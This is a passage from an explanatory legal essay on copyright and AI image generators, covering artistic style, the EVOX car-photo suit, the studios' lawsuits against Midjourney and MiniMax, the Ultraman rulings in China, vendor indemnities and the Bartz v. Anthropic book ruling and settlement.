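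Courts have applied the same principle to photographs and cartoons. In 2001 the First Circuit refused to protect Yankee Candle's style of filling its labels with borderless photographs, and in 2020 a Michigan court rejected a claim to own the anime style.

These cases were easy because the claimants described their styles so broadly. "Style" can mean anything from "anime" to the way one illustrator draws hands, and the narrower the description, the more it sounds like the expression in a particular picture. Copyright also protects original combinations of ordinary elements, as the greeting-card case showed, and a style is such a combination. The Ninth Circuit's intrinsic test makes style even harder to separate from expression, because jurors who compare "total concept and feel" are bound to notice style.

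### The New Yorker cover and the film poster

The best-known case in which imitation of style contributed to infringement concerned Saul Steinberg's 1976 cover for *The New Yorker*, which shows the world as a self-absorbed Manhattanite might see it. The view is west from Ninth Avenue, over about four blocks of detailed buildings, cars and pedestrians. Beyond the Hudson River is a brown strip marked "Jersey", and behind that the rest of the United States is a green shape with a few rocks and the names of seven cities and two states, as CaseBriefsCo's *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* describes it.

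In 1984 Columbia Pictures advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster showing the opposite view, east across Manhattan and the Atlantic to a cluster of Russian buildings. The film's three main characters stood in front. Columbia's art director admitted seeing Steinberg's cover and kept a print of it in the office, according to Quimbee's *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*, so there was little doubt about copying in fact. Columbia argued that it had taken only an idea and that two views of Manhattan were bound to look alike.

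Judge Louis Stanton ruled for Steinberg without a trial in June 1987 and set a hearing on damages for that September (Los Angeles Times, 1987). In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries*, Stanton (1987) agreed that anyone could draw the world from a New Yorker's self-centred point of view. But he regarded style as one ingredient of expression, and gave weight to the poster's use of Steinberg's sketchy, whimsical manner and spiky lettering.

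The case does not prove that style can be copyrighted, though people sometimes cite it that way. Columbia's poster shared much more than a style with Steinberg's cover. Both pictures looked down on about four blocks from a similar height, with less detail beyond the river, a band of blue wash for the sky and a red line at the horizon. The water towers, the cars and a red sign over a parking lot were nearly interchangeable, and ornaments from Steinberg's buildings appeared on Columbia's, sometimes in different places. If the poster had shown a Parisian café in Steinberg's style, Columbia would probably have won. The shared style made the other similarities harder to explain away, but it is unclear how much it mattered beyond that.

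### Sobel's argument

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel thinks the slogan "you can't copyright style" is probably wrong. *Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) begins with Hollie Mengert, an illustrator who works in animation. In October 2022, a Reddit user trained Stable Diffusion further on 32 of Mengert's illustrations. The resulting model produced new pictures with different compositions but the same overall look. Sobel thinks that, on an even-handed reading of the law, this could infringe.

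Sobel defines style as a combination of expressive choices that belongs to a work or group of works as a whole. It is settled law that copyright can protect such a combination in a single picture, even if anyone is free to use each choice separately. More contentiously, Sobel argues that the combination can extend over several works, because courts already look across an artist's or author's works to find what copyright protects. A comic-strip character, for instance, exists across hundreds of drawings rather than in any single one.

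Sobel attributes the difficulty to the test for similarity. Judges have to break a picture into its elements and filter out the unprotected ones, which they say they are bad at, and someone also has to judge the picture as a whole, by intuition. Style is the hardest thing to assess this way, because people recognise it at once but struggle to describe it. Developers have built image models to find and reproduce the similarities that courts find hardest to analyse.

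Sobel is describing what courts have done, and says there are good arguments for protecting less. The description is persuasive, but a character is easier to protect than a style because a court can say who the character is and what they look like. A court that protected Mengert's style would have to tell other illustrators what to avoid, and "soft shapes and bright colours" would cover the work of many people in animation. Most judges will probably keep looking for a single picture that the output resembles. Sobel's argument is more likely to help an artist whose works repeat something specific.

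### Three pictures after one illustrator

Suppose an illustrator paints in rust, teal and cream, with a nearly dry brush that lets the paper show through. In dozens of the pictures a door stands by itself in the open air, ajar, with a cat's tail disappearing round it. One picture, *Night Ferry*, looks straight down from the mast at a deck where suitcases form a spiral round a sleeping child, and the shadow of the mast points at the child like the hand of a clock. Three people then use an image generator that trained on all of this. (The illustrator and the pictures are invented.)

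The first user asks for a tram depot and adds the illustrator's name. The picture has the illustrator's three colours and dry brushwork, but nothing else in common with the illustrator's work. It does not infringe. The illustrator can prove that the model trained on the pictures and that the user was trying to imitate them, but that establishes only copying in fact. The claim also requires that the user took protected expression, and the user took only a palette and a technique. If the user advertised the picture under the illustrator's name, the illustrator would have a different complaint, closer to the one about Midjourney's list.

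The second person gets an image of a beach at noon, with a door standing on the sand and a cat's tail disappearing around it. The door is plain white and the cat is striped, whereas the illustrator's door has peeling blue panels and the cat is always black with a kinked tail. This is the hardest of the three cases. A door alone in a landscape is an old surrealist device, but the departing cat is the illustrator's own joke, repeated across dozens of pictures, and Sobel thinks courts should consider that sort of repetition. Still, the generator has drawn its own door and cat, and what the image shares with the illustrator's work looks more like the idea of the joke than a copy of any drawing of it. The illustrator would probably lose. If the image had included the blue panels and the kinked tail, the illustrator would have a good claim even though the beach was new.

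The third person asks for a photograph of a railway platform at dawn, seen from above, and never mentions the illustrator. The picture is in cold greys and looks nothing like a painting. It shows suitcases in a spiral round a sleeping child, seen from directly overhead, with the shadow of a signal post pointing at the child. This probably infringes *Night Ferry*. A picture of a railway platform does not need the spiral or the pointing shadow, and together with the viewpoint they make up most of what was original in the composition. Changing the painting to a photograph does not avoid infringement, because a copyright owner's rights include adaptations. The illustrator could still lose, as the jury's verdict in the Miles Davis tattoo case shows.

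Someone who knew the illustrator's work would identify the tram depot as the imitation and might overlook the platform. This is why artists and lawyers often misunderstand each other about AI. It is reasonable to check a generated picture by asking which single picture it might be a version of, because general resemblance to an artist's work is a poor guide to copyright risk.

### EVOX and the photographs of cars

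EVOX Productions, a small company in Chino, California, has photographed nearly every car model sold in the United States since 2000 and licenses the pictures to dealers and websites. On 2 July 2026 it sued Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, in federal court in Los Angeles. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges that one of LAION's lists linked to at least 103,957 of EVOX's photographs, many with its file names in the addresses, and that the companies copied the photographs to train their models. EVOX sued Midjourney separately on 30 July, in EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement* (2026).

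EVOX also says that the generators' pictures of cars copy its way of photographing them. It traditionally put each car on a turntable in a studio with a curved white background and grey walls that gave the paintwork soft reflections without tinting it. The camera stood level with the top of the wheel wells. EVOX says that Stability, Runway and DeviantArt's tools reproduce that combination for every make and model, although photographers could choose among countless angles, heights and lighting set-ups. Its main example is a 2021 Ford Explorer, shown beside each tool's version. It does not claim to own a white background or a three-quarter view by itself.

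Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss EVOX's claims on 12 October, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Stability argued that EVOX wants to own a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. It also argued that training was fair use, that users rather than Stability make the pictures, and that under the Ninth Circuit's GitHub ruling, generating a new picture without EVOX's watermark does not count as removing the watermark. Runway and DeviantArt made similar arguments and said they had not trained the model. The hearing is due on 11 January 2027, and no ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

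The companies have the stronger argument about outputs. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company* (Kaplan, 2005), a photographer sued over a beer billboard that resembled his portrait of a basketball star. Judge Lewis Kaplan framed the central question as how much of what the advertisers had almost certainly imitated was protected. He let the claim proceed because the photographer had arranged the man, the clothes and the pose, as well as choosing the angle and the light. By contrast, EVOX did not arrange the Explorer, which looks as Ford designed it.

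A closer comparison is a 2003 Ninth Circuit decision about photographs of a blue vodka bottle. The court held that two photographers' pictures were bound to look alike because both showed the same bottle, and that only a virtually identical picture would infringe. EVOX's own wording does not fit that standard well. EVOX says the generated cars appear at "approximately" the same distance and height as its own, and objects that the tools do not use approaches that "differ significantly from EVOX's style".

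EVOX has better evidence that the models learned from its work. A model trained on 100,000 photographs of cars taken in the same way would probably learn to produce similar images, although other sellers also photograph cars on white backgrounds. EVOX's claim about training does not depend on the outputs. The main problem with that claim, apart from fair use, may be the three-year limit for copyright suits. Stability says that period began by October 2022, when both the model and LAION's lists were public. EVOX says it could not have discovered the copying before July 2023, which would make its suit just in time, but Andersen's suit had been in the news six months earlier, which will not help EVOX's argument.

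EVOX's claim against Hugging Face is about copies of its photographs, not style. EVOX says the site hosted a dataset of car pictures that included 225 of its photographs, and that people downloaded the dataset at least 90,000 times.

### Harm to the market

Artists who accept that nobody owns a style can still argue that AI pictures harm them financially. In their amended complaint, Andersen and the others said that DreamUp had produced so many AI pictures on DeviantArt that they were crowding out the site's human artists. This was part of their contract claim, and Orrick rejected the argument because nothing in DeviantArt's terms required the site to protect members from competition. EVOX says that people can generate a car picture for less than a dollar, which undercuts its licences.

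The usual reply is that copyright has never protected artists from competitors who imitate their style. A human illustrator may study Rutkowski's paintings, learn to paint like him and sell the results for less, and Rutkowski has no legal remedy. On this view, an output that copies no protected expression does no harm that the law recognises, even if it wins many customers.

That reply answers a claim that the output infringes. The market argument matters more in a dispute about training, where the company has copied whole pictures and has to justify the copying as fair use. Judges then consider the effect on the market for the originals. In its 2025 report on training, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted that copyright does not protect style as such, but thought that a model's imitations of style could count as harm to an artist's market even when no output was substantially similar to any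 particular work. In an earlier report, on digital replicas, the Office had declined to recommend a new right in artistic style, but noted that training on an artist's works in order to imitate them might sometimes support an infringement claim. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* criticised the 2025 report as rushed and wrong about fair use.

The companies can point to the Ninth Circuit's 1992 decision in *Sega v. Accolade*. Accolade had copied Sega's game code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and the court excused the copying even though the new games competed with Sega's. The artists can answer that Accolade wanted technical requirements, which copyright does not cover, whereas training a model to paint like Rutkowski uses the expression in his paintings. Judges in the book cases have disagreed about this kind of competition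 from new works, known as "market dilution", and Orrick may have to rule on it for pictures in 2027.

Even if the artists win on that point, the ruling would protect them only from companies that copied their work without permission. A company could license pictures by other illustrators who already paint in Rutkowski's style and train a model on those. The model would compete with Rutkowski just as much, and he would have no copyright claim against the company unless the licensed pictures or the model's outputs copied one of his own.

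## The film studios' lawsuit against Midjourney and the Ultraman rulings

Film studios own the copyright in their characters, though nobody owns a style, and in 2025 three studios sued Midjourney for generating images of their characters. Disney and Universal sued first, on 11 June. They opened their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) by calling the image generator a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies of Darth Vader, Elsa, Shrek and others. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September over characters such as Superman, Scooby-Doo and Bugs Bunny. The parties signed a *Joint Stipulation to Consolidate Cases* (2025), and Judge John Kronstadt of the federal trial court in Los Angeles now handles the two suits as one.

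### What testers typed and what came back

In most of the studios' examples, the prompt named a character and Midjourney drew it, as when "Homer Simpson, animated" produced Homer. These examples show that Midjourney draws the characters well and does not refuse to. The examples in which the prompt names no character are more awkward for the company. Many of them come from experiments that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Reid Southen, a film artist, published in January 2024.

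| Prompt (technical settings omitted) | What came back, according to the studios | What the user chose |
|---|---|---|
| "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" | Yoda | The character |
| "black armor with light sword, movie screencap" | Darth Vader and the Mandalorian | A costume and a weapon |
| "popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin" | The Simpsons | A decade and a skin colour |
| "Superhero fight scene" | Spider-Man | A genre |
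| "animated toys" | Characters from *Toy Story* | A subject |
| "screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa | Only the kind of image |

Someone who types "black armor with light sword" probably wants Darth Vader, and a court might see little difference between that prompt and one that names him. Midjourney also drew Pixar's toys when given the prompt "animated toys", but the same reasoning doesn't apply there because toys can be drawn in many ways.

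Marcus and Southen were looking for copies, though, and the studios chose pictures that helped their case, so neither set of examples shows how often an ordinary request for toys produces Buzz Lightyear. That frequency does not affect whether a particular picture infringes, but it could affect damages and perhaps fair use. The scale of demand is less in doubt, since the case involves tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works, according to a court order described in 43(B)log's *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet.

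Before suing, Disney and Universal wrote to Midjourney asking it to stop. Midjourney replied to Disney once, in December 2024, to say it was reviewing the letter, and did not reply to Universal. Midjourney already blocks prompts that ask for nudity or violence, so the studios argue that it could block their characters too.

The studios can ask for up to $150,000 for each work that Midjourney wilfully infringed, without proving what they lost. American law applies that limit to each work infringed, not to each image, so the maximum for a million images of Elsa from *Frozen* would be the same as for one. The studios may claim Midjourney's profits instead, which could be worth more, since the company reportedly took in $300 million in 2024.

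### Why characters carry the clearest risk

Copyright protects a character in any pose or setting, so its owner does not have to point to a particular film frame. An illustrator who thinks a generated picture copies a painting does have to identify the painting. A picture of Yoda washing dishes still depicts the protected character, even if no film ever showed him doing it. A model can therefore generate infringing characters even if its developer removed duplicates from the training data and it never closely reproduces a single picture. Matthew Sag calls this the Snoopy problem.

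The owner of a famous character also has less trouble with the other parts of an infringement claim. Midjourney can hardly argue that its training data didn't include *Star Wars*, or that its model arrived at C-3PO independently. Filtration removes less from a character like Shrek than from a weather app, because function dictates very little of his appearance. Jurors applying the intrinsic test will recognise him at once.

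Models also learn these characters unusually well because posters, toys, reviews and fan art repeat the same face across the web, usually with the name beside it. That probably explains why a prompt as vague as "screencap" produces an image of Spider-Man.

Copyright in a character eventually expires. Since January 2024, Americans have been free to copy Mickey Mouse as he looked in *Steamboat Willie* in 1928. The 1929 and 1930 versions have since become free to use, but later ones have not. Disney's Snow White, who appears in one of the studios' examples, is protected by US copyright until the end of 2032.

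### The Batmobile test, applied to a Minion

Not every figure in a story counts as a character that copyright protects separately. The Ninth Circuit set out its test in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Mark Towle built full-size replicas of the Batmobile and sold them for about $90,000 each, and he argued that copyright did not protect a car. The court asked three things of a character:

1. It generally has physical as well as conceptual qualities, meaning a look and also a personality or a role.
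2. It is "sufficiently delineated" for people to recognise it as the same character wherever it appears. Its traits have to be consistent, but its exact appearance may change.
3. It is "especially distinctive" and contains "some unique elements of expression". A magician in the usual magician's clothes would fail.

The Batmobile met all three conditions. It had been Batman's bat-like, gadget-filled crime-fighting car through decades of redesign, and Towle lost.

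One of Marcus and Southen's prompts was "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls", and the studios say that Midjourney produced Minions in response, the small henchmen from Universal's *Despicable Me* films. Minions have physical qualities, which Universal describes as a yellow, capsule-shaped body, one or two brown eyes, little or no hair, no visible nose or ears, black gloves and metal goggles. They also have conceptual qualities, as the excitable, babbling servants of a would-be supervillain. They meet the second condition because audiences have recognised them since 2010, even though they vary in height, hair and number of eyes. They meet the third because their yellow capsule shape and goggles distinguish them from the stock figure of the bungling henchman.

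So Universal owns the Minion as a character, but it still has to show that the picture copied protected expression. The user asked for yellow skin, goggles and overalls, which anyone is free to use. A picture of a canary in goggles and overalls would have fit the prompt without infringing. The user did not ask for a capsule-shaped body, black gloves or a missing nose. If the picture has them, as Universal says, the model added them, and Universal should pass the extrinsic test comfortably. It does not matter that a still picture can't show a Minion's personality, since Towle's Batmobile replicas infringed even though they did not fight crime.

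Less famous creators may find the test hard to pass. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit refused to protect the Moodsters, five colour-coded figures who each stood for an emotion, when their creator sued Disney over *Inside Out*, because their looks and names had changed too much from one version to the next. In 2025 the court held that Eleanor, the Ford Mustang in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, was not a protected character. An illustrator who has drawn a creature only once or twice would do better to rely on the copyright in those drawings.

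### Who makes the copy

The user who typed the prompt could be liable, and so could the company, as the maker of the picture or as someone responsible for what its users do.

Users are legally the easiest to hold liable, but they are the least worth suing. Someone who asks for an image of Darth Vader and gets one has at least helped to cause a copy, and infringement does not require bad intent. The US has no general exception for private copying, so a person who only keeps the picture would rely on fair use, probably with some success. A person who sells it on T-shirts would have little chance with that defense. In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney cited fan art, experiments and social commentary as legitimate reasons to draw famous characters.

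Bloomberg's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes a lawyer, Randall McCarthy, who notes that users may alter a picture before using it and says nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". That is too generous to users, because in *Sega v. Accolade* the Ninth Circuit treated copies made on the way to a finished product as possible infringements and excused them only as fair use. The article's broader point is sounder. Outputs differ, so courts may have to judge them one at a time, which would be slow and expensive for a studio with millions of them to complain about.

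The studios' main claim is that Midjourney infringes directly, both when it trains the model and when it delivers the pictures. Midjourney's natural defence on the pictures is that the subscriber makes the copy. In 2008 the federal appeal court in New York held that a cable company did not copy films when its customers pressed "record" on video recorders kept on the company's premises. The judges compared the company to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier.

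However, a Midjourney subscriber doesn't supply a picture of Yoda the way a copy shop's customer supplies the book to be copied. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on the same distinction in a 2014 dissent about streamed television. He wrote that video-on-demand services respond to customers as automatically as a photocopier does, but added, "They choose the content." In a 2019 case against the property site Zillow, the Ninth Circuit framed the test as whether a company controlled the copying beyond running its website, selected the material, or instigated the copying.

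Midjourney could reply that it did not choose Darth Vader or any other character. Its chief executive, David Holz, once described collecting training data as grabbing everything available and dumping it in a huge file. This argument is probably weaker than the studios', because a shop that stocks every film still supplies each one. It is weakest for the prompt "animated toys", where the user did not choose the character either. American courts have not settled the question for generative AI.

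Midjourney also shows subscribers' pictures on a public page called Explore, where anyone can search for "Shrek" and find pictures of him. The studios say that the company curates the results. If its staff select the pictures, Midjourney itself seems to be displaying them publicly, whoever generated them. Zillow was liable for photographs that its moderators had selected and tagged for search, but not for those that had merely passed through its system. If Explore runs automatically, Midjourney has a better defence.

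Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. also sued MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the Hailuo AI generator. On 22 May 2026 a judge in the same Los Angeles court refused to dismiss the suit. The judge found that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement both in training and in outputs that were "near perfect likenesses" of their characters, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The ruling lets the direct and secondary claims proceed, Bloomberg's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported. It is the closest precedent Judge Kronstadt has, though it does not bind him and plausibility is a low standard.

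### Cox v. Sony and the claim over users' acts

The studios pleaded two kinds of secondary liability, contributory and vicarious, as a fallback in case Midjourney succeeds in arguing that its subscribers make the copies. Contributory liability is for helping or encouraging someone else's infringement. Vicarious liability is for profiting directly from infringement that one has the right and ability to control.

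In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability for copyright infringement. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider that received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of subscribers. The Court held that Cox was not liable because contributory liability requires intent, and continuing to provide a service while knowing about infringement is no longer enough to show it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that there are only two ways to show intent. The copyright owner must prove that the defendant took specific steps to encourage infringement, or that its service has no substantial use apart from infringement.

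*Cox* weakens the complaint the studios drafted in June 2025. The Ninth Circuit used to hold an online service liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take "simple measures" against it. Disney and Universal wrote much of their contributory claim to fit that test, citing the letters Midjourney ignored as proof of knowledge and prompt filters as the simple measure. After *Cox*, neither knowledge nor a failure to filter establishes the claim. Midjourney also plainly has non-infringing uses, such as drawing a lighthouse, so the studios' remaining route to contributory liability is inducement.

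In July Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to rule for it on contributory infringement without waiting for the evidence, a strategy that had already worked for OpenAI, according to *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Midjourney argued that no evidence showed it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

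The studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading a decision about internet providers, and that the decision does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They called their complaints "replete" with allegations of intent and pointed out that the motion did not address vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney answered that the studios had relied on unreasonable inferences and other people's conduct, and had alleged no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

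The studios' best evidence of inducement is again the Explore page, which displays prompts alongside the pictures, so a visitor who likes somebody's Iron Man can copy the prompt. Warner Bros. also alleged that Midjourney at first blocked subscribers from animating pictures of copyrighted characters, then lifted the block. Many of the studios' other examples are less useful. Reddit posts in which users share their Stormtroopers and swap prompts show what subscribers want, not what Midjourney urged them to do. But a judge deciding a motion like this one must assume that the studios' allegations are true, so their inducement theory may well survive.

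The vicarious claim looks stronger. The Supreme Court did not rule on vicarious liability in *Cox*, and a lower court had already cleared Cox of it because the company earned the same monthly fee whether or not a customer pirated music. Midjourney also charges monthly fees, from $10 to $120, and will no doubt make the comparison. The studios can answer that their characters attract subscribers, that more expensive plans include more generating time, and that Midjourney has a control over what its model draws that Cox never had over the internet.

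Judge Kronstadt could therefore grant the motion and still leave most of the suit standing, because the direct and vicarious claims would continue. He would probably dispose of the inducement claim along with the contributory claim. Since *Cox*, another court has held that inducement is only a way of showing intent, not a separate claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026). No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December 2026.

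### Training data, and the studios' own use of AI

Midjourney's main defence is fair use, which courts have mostly considered in cases about books. It also pleads "unclean hands", the principle that a court may refuse to help a claimant who has behaved just as badly. Midjourney alleges that the studios have also downloaded and copied millions of images without licences. Both sides have spent much of 2026 arguing over what evidence they must hand over.

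The studios' larger gain was access to Midjourney's training data. On 29 September Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin, who supervises the exchange of evidence, approved an agreed procedure for that access. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) sets out the terms. Midjourney must copy every image and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with the captions and other stored data about each picture, into cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, and the studios may question that person.

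The studios' experts will be able to count the Minions in Midjourney's training data and read their captions. Few copyright owners have had comparable access, and Sarah Andersen had to begin her case by searching a public website. If thousands of captions say "Minion", Midjourney will find it harder to argue that the resemblance is an accidental result of training on so many images. The data could also help Midjourney, for instance if most of the Minion images turn out to be fan art and merchandise photographs rather than frames from Universal's films, although those pictures also contain the character.

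Midjourney in turn sought information about the studios' own use of AI. It argued that a studio that trains image models on other people's work concedes that the technology produces something new. Judge Richlin mostly disagreed on 15 June. He reasoned that the first fair use factor concerns what Midjourney did with the studios' works, and that "everybody else is doing it" is not a defence to infringement. 43(B)log questions his reasoning on the first factor, because a studio training a similar model would be copying for the same purpose as Midjourney.

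The judge did order the studios to hand over documents on AI tools that generate pictures or video for consumers and feature the characters in the suit, including the tools' training data. He thought these documents could be relevant to market harm. They might well hurt Midjourney's case, because a studio that sells or licenses its own character generator has a market that Midjourney could harm. According to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), Midjourney asked for a review of the limits on 29 June, arguing that the studios' own scraping would be "powerful evidence" that the industry regards it as fair use. No report of a decision on the request had appeared by early December.

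Midjourney also asked for the prompts that the studios' lawyers tried but left out of the complaints, and Judge Richlin refused. Lawyers' preparation for a lawsuit is confidential, and he held that typing prompts into Midjourney did not change that, even though its terms make prompts public by default. Midjourney can still search its own records for them. 43(B)log expresses unease about the result because the ruling makes it harder to find out how much effort an infringing picture took. That information would be very useful, because a company whose model produced Elsa on the second attempt is in a different position from one whose filters failed only on the two-hundredth.

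### The Ultraman rulings

Chinese courts have already decided two cases much like the studios', both about Ultraman, the silver-and-red giant from a Japanese television series that began in 1966. The same Shanghai licensee brought both.

The Guangzhou Internet Court gave the first judgment in February 2024. The defendant ran a website that offered AI chat and drawing to paying members, using another company's model. When the licensee asked for Ultraman, the site returned pictures that the court found substantially similar to Ultraman Tiga, the hero of a 1996 series. The court held that pictures closely matching the character's original features infringed the right of reproduction, and that pictures combining those features with new ones, such as long hair, infringed the right of adaptation. Because the character was famous and people in China could easily watch the series online, the court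 inferred that the defendant had access to the work.

The court held the website's operator liable for copying, although the operator had neither trained the model nor chosen the prompt. It also found that the operator had failed in its duty of care, because it had not given rights holders a way to complain, warned users against infringing other people's rights, or labelled its pictures as AI-generated, as China's 2023 rules on generative AI services required. The operator had begun filtering the word "Ultraman" once the case started, but the name "Tiga" still produced pictures of him, and the court ordered more thorough filtering. The court refused to order the deletion of training data, because the operator had not done the training. The licensee had asked for 300,000 yuan and got 10,000, about $1,400.

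In the second case, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in September 2024, and an appeal court upheld the judgment that December. This platform let users train small add-on models (LoRAs) on pictures they uploaded. Some users uploaded pictures of Ultraman and shared the resulting models, which other users could then use to generate him. The court held the platform liable for contributing to users' infringement, rather than for infringing directly, because users had supplied the pictures. It awarded 30,000 yuan, about $4,100.

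The Hangzhou judges set the level of care required of the platform based on the type of service, how it made money, how famous the work was, how obvious the infringement was, and whether the platform had taken reasonable precautions. Ultraman is very famous, and the add-on models were easy to find in the platform's recommended sections, so the platform should have known about the infringement.

The different results fit the facts of the two cases. The Guangzhou service could already draw Ultraman when the user arrived, while users had to train the Hangzhou service to do so. Midjourney is much closer to the Guangzhou service, but its position is worse in one respect because it trained its own model.

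A later case in Shanghai ended better for the platform. Much as in Hangzhou, a user had trained and shared an add-on model of a character, here Medusa from the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The court held the user liable but not the platform, which it found had met its duty of care. So a Chinese platform that hosts users' add-ons can avoid liability if it takes reasonable precautions.

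The Hangzhou court asked whether the platform should have known about the infringement and what it did in response, but in American law *Cox* now makes that question nearly irrelevant to contributory liability. An American copyright owner with the same facts would have to show that the platform's recommendations invited users to infringe, or bring a vicarious claim. Potential damages are much higher in the United States, though. The most that Disney can ask for a single film is about a hundred times what the licensee won in Guangzhou, which may be why a Chinese operator could treat an occasional Ultraman image as a cost of business.

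### What vendors' indemnities cover

Some AI vendors offer an indemnity, a contract term under which the vendor defends the customer against a claim that an output infringes copyright and pays the damages or settlement. Many companies that buy AI tools assume they have this protection. An indemnity does not stop the copyright owner from suing the customer, and it seldom covers related costs such as destroying printed brochures.

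OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers. OpenAI covers its programming interface and its business versions of ChatGPT. Microsoft covers its Copilot products, and also covers OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service if the customer has put the required safeguards in place. Google makes separate promises to cover claims over its training data and claims over what its listed cloud and office tools generate. People on free or personal plans generally get no such protection.

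The exclusions are similar, and three of them matter for characters:

- **Deliberate or obvious copying.** All three vendors exclude output that the customer knew, or should have known, was likely to infringe. Someone who types "Darth Vader" cannot expect help.
- **The customer's own material.** If the customer uploads a picture without the right to use it and asks for a variation, the customer bears the risk. Switching off or evading the vendor's filters also forfeits cover.
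- **Trademarks.** The vendors exclude trademark claims over how a customer uses an output in business. Studios register many of their characters as trademarks, so a studio that objects to a Minion on a plumber's van can sue on both grounds, and the customer would face the trademark claim alone.

The words "should have known" are harsh on a customer who did nothing wrong. Suppose a marketing assistant asks for "a cheerful yellow helper in goggles", gets a Minion and prints it on a leaflet. The assistant never requested the character, but the vendor can fairly say that anyone would have recognised it. If the same prompt had returned a creature from an obscure webcomic, the assistant could not have known, and the indemnity should apply. The indemnity therefore gives customers less protection against owners of famous characters, such as Disney, than against owners they have never heard of.

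Midjourney has taken the opposite approach, warning in its terms for years that if subscribers knowingly infringe and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Vendors revise such terms often, so buyers should read the version in their contract. They should also check any generated character that seems familiar before publishing it.

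## Rulings on books, from training to generated summaries

Midjourney argues that training an image generator is fair use, but no American court has ruled on the question, so the best guide is two rulings about books. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco decided that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training text models on them. The rulings hurt artists less than they might seem to. Anthropic still paid $1.5 billion over how it got the books, and Meta won mainly because the writers suing it had brought the wrong evidence.

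### What Anthropic did with seven million books

Three authors, led by the thriller writer Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024. In 2021 and 2022 the company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries such as Library Genesis (LibGen), which was quicker than negotiating with publishers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 the company began buying printed books by the million, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the files from both sources in a permanent library and chose books from it to train its models.

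Judge William Alsup ruled partly for each side in *Bartz v. Anthropic* because he considered each use of the books separately. He found the purpose of training "exceedingly transformative", since Anthropic had copied the books so that a model could learn to write something else, much as people read novels before writing their own. The books' creative nature counted against the company. Anthropic had copied them whole, but Alsup thought that reasonable because a model needs a great deal of text and Claude was not giving the books to users.

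The authors argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said that copyright does not protect authors from new works that copy nothing. He also refused to count lost licence fees as harm. Companies do pay for licences to train on books, but in his view the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market for those licences.

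The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not claimed that Claude gave anyone a copy of their work. Alsup assumed in their favour that the model had memorised some books, but this made no difference because Anthropic's filters kept copied passages from users. He wrote that the case would have been different if infringing text had reached users. According to the studios, Midjourney's subscribers received pictures of Yoda, so *Bartz* helps that company less than it might seem to.

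Alsup also ruled that the scanning was fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed, so the number of copies stayed the same. He did not excuse the pirated library. Anthropic said it had downloaded the books to train on them, but it kept them even after deciding not to train on them, and each one replaced a copy it could have bought. Alsup doubted that any company could justify pirating books that were on sale, even if it trained on them at once and then deleted them. The training itself remained fair use wherever the books came from, so Anthropic's infringement was downloading and keeping the pirated copies.

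### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of nearly everyone with a registered book in the two largest pirate collections. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a work, damages for about 482,000 books could in theory have exceeded $70 billion. Anthropic agreed to settle before the trial.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. Authors and publishers will receive about $3,000 a book and have claimed about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). She set aside roughly $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's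 *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. That is less than 7% of the settlement.

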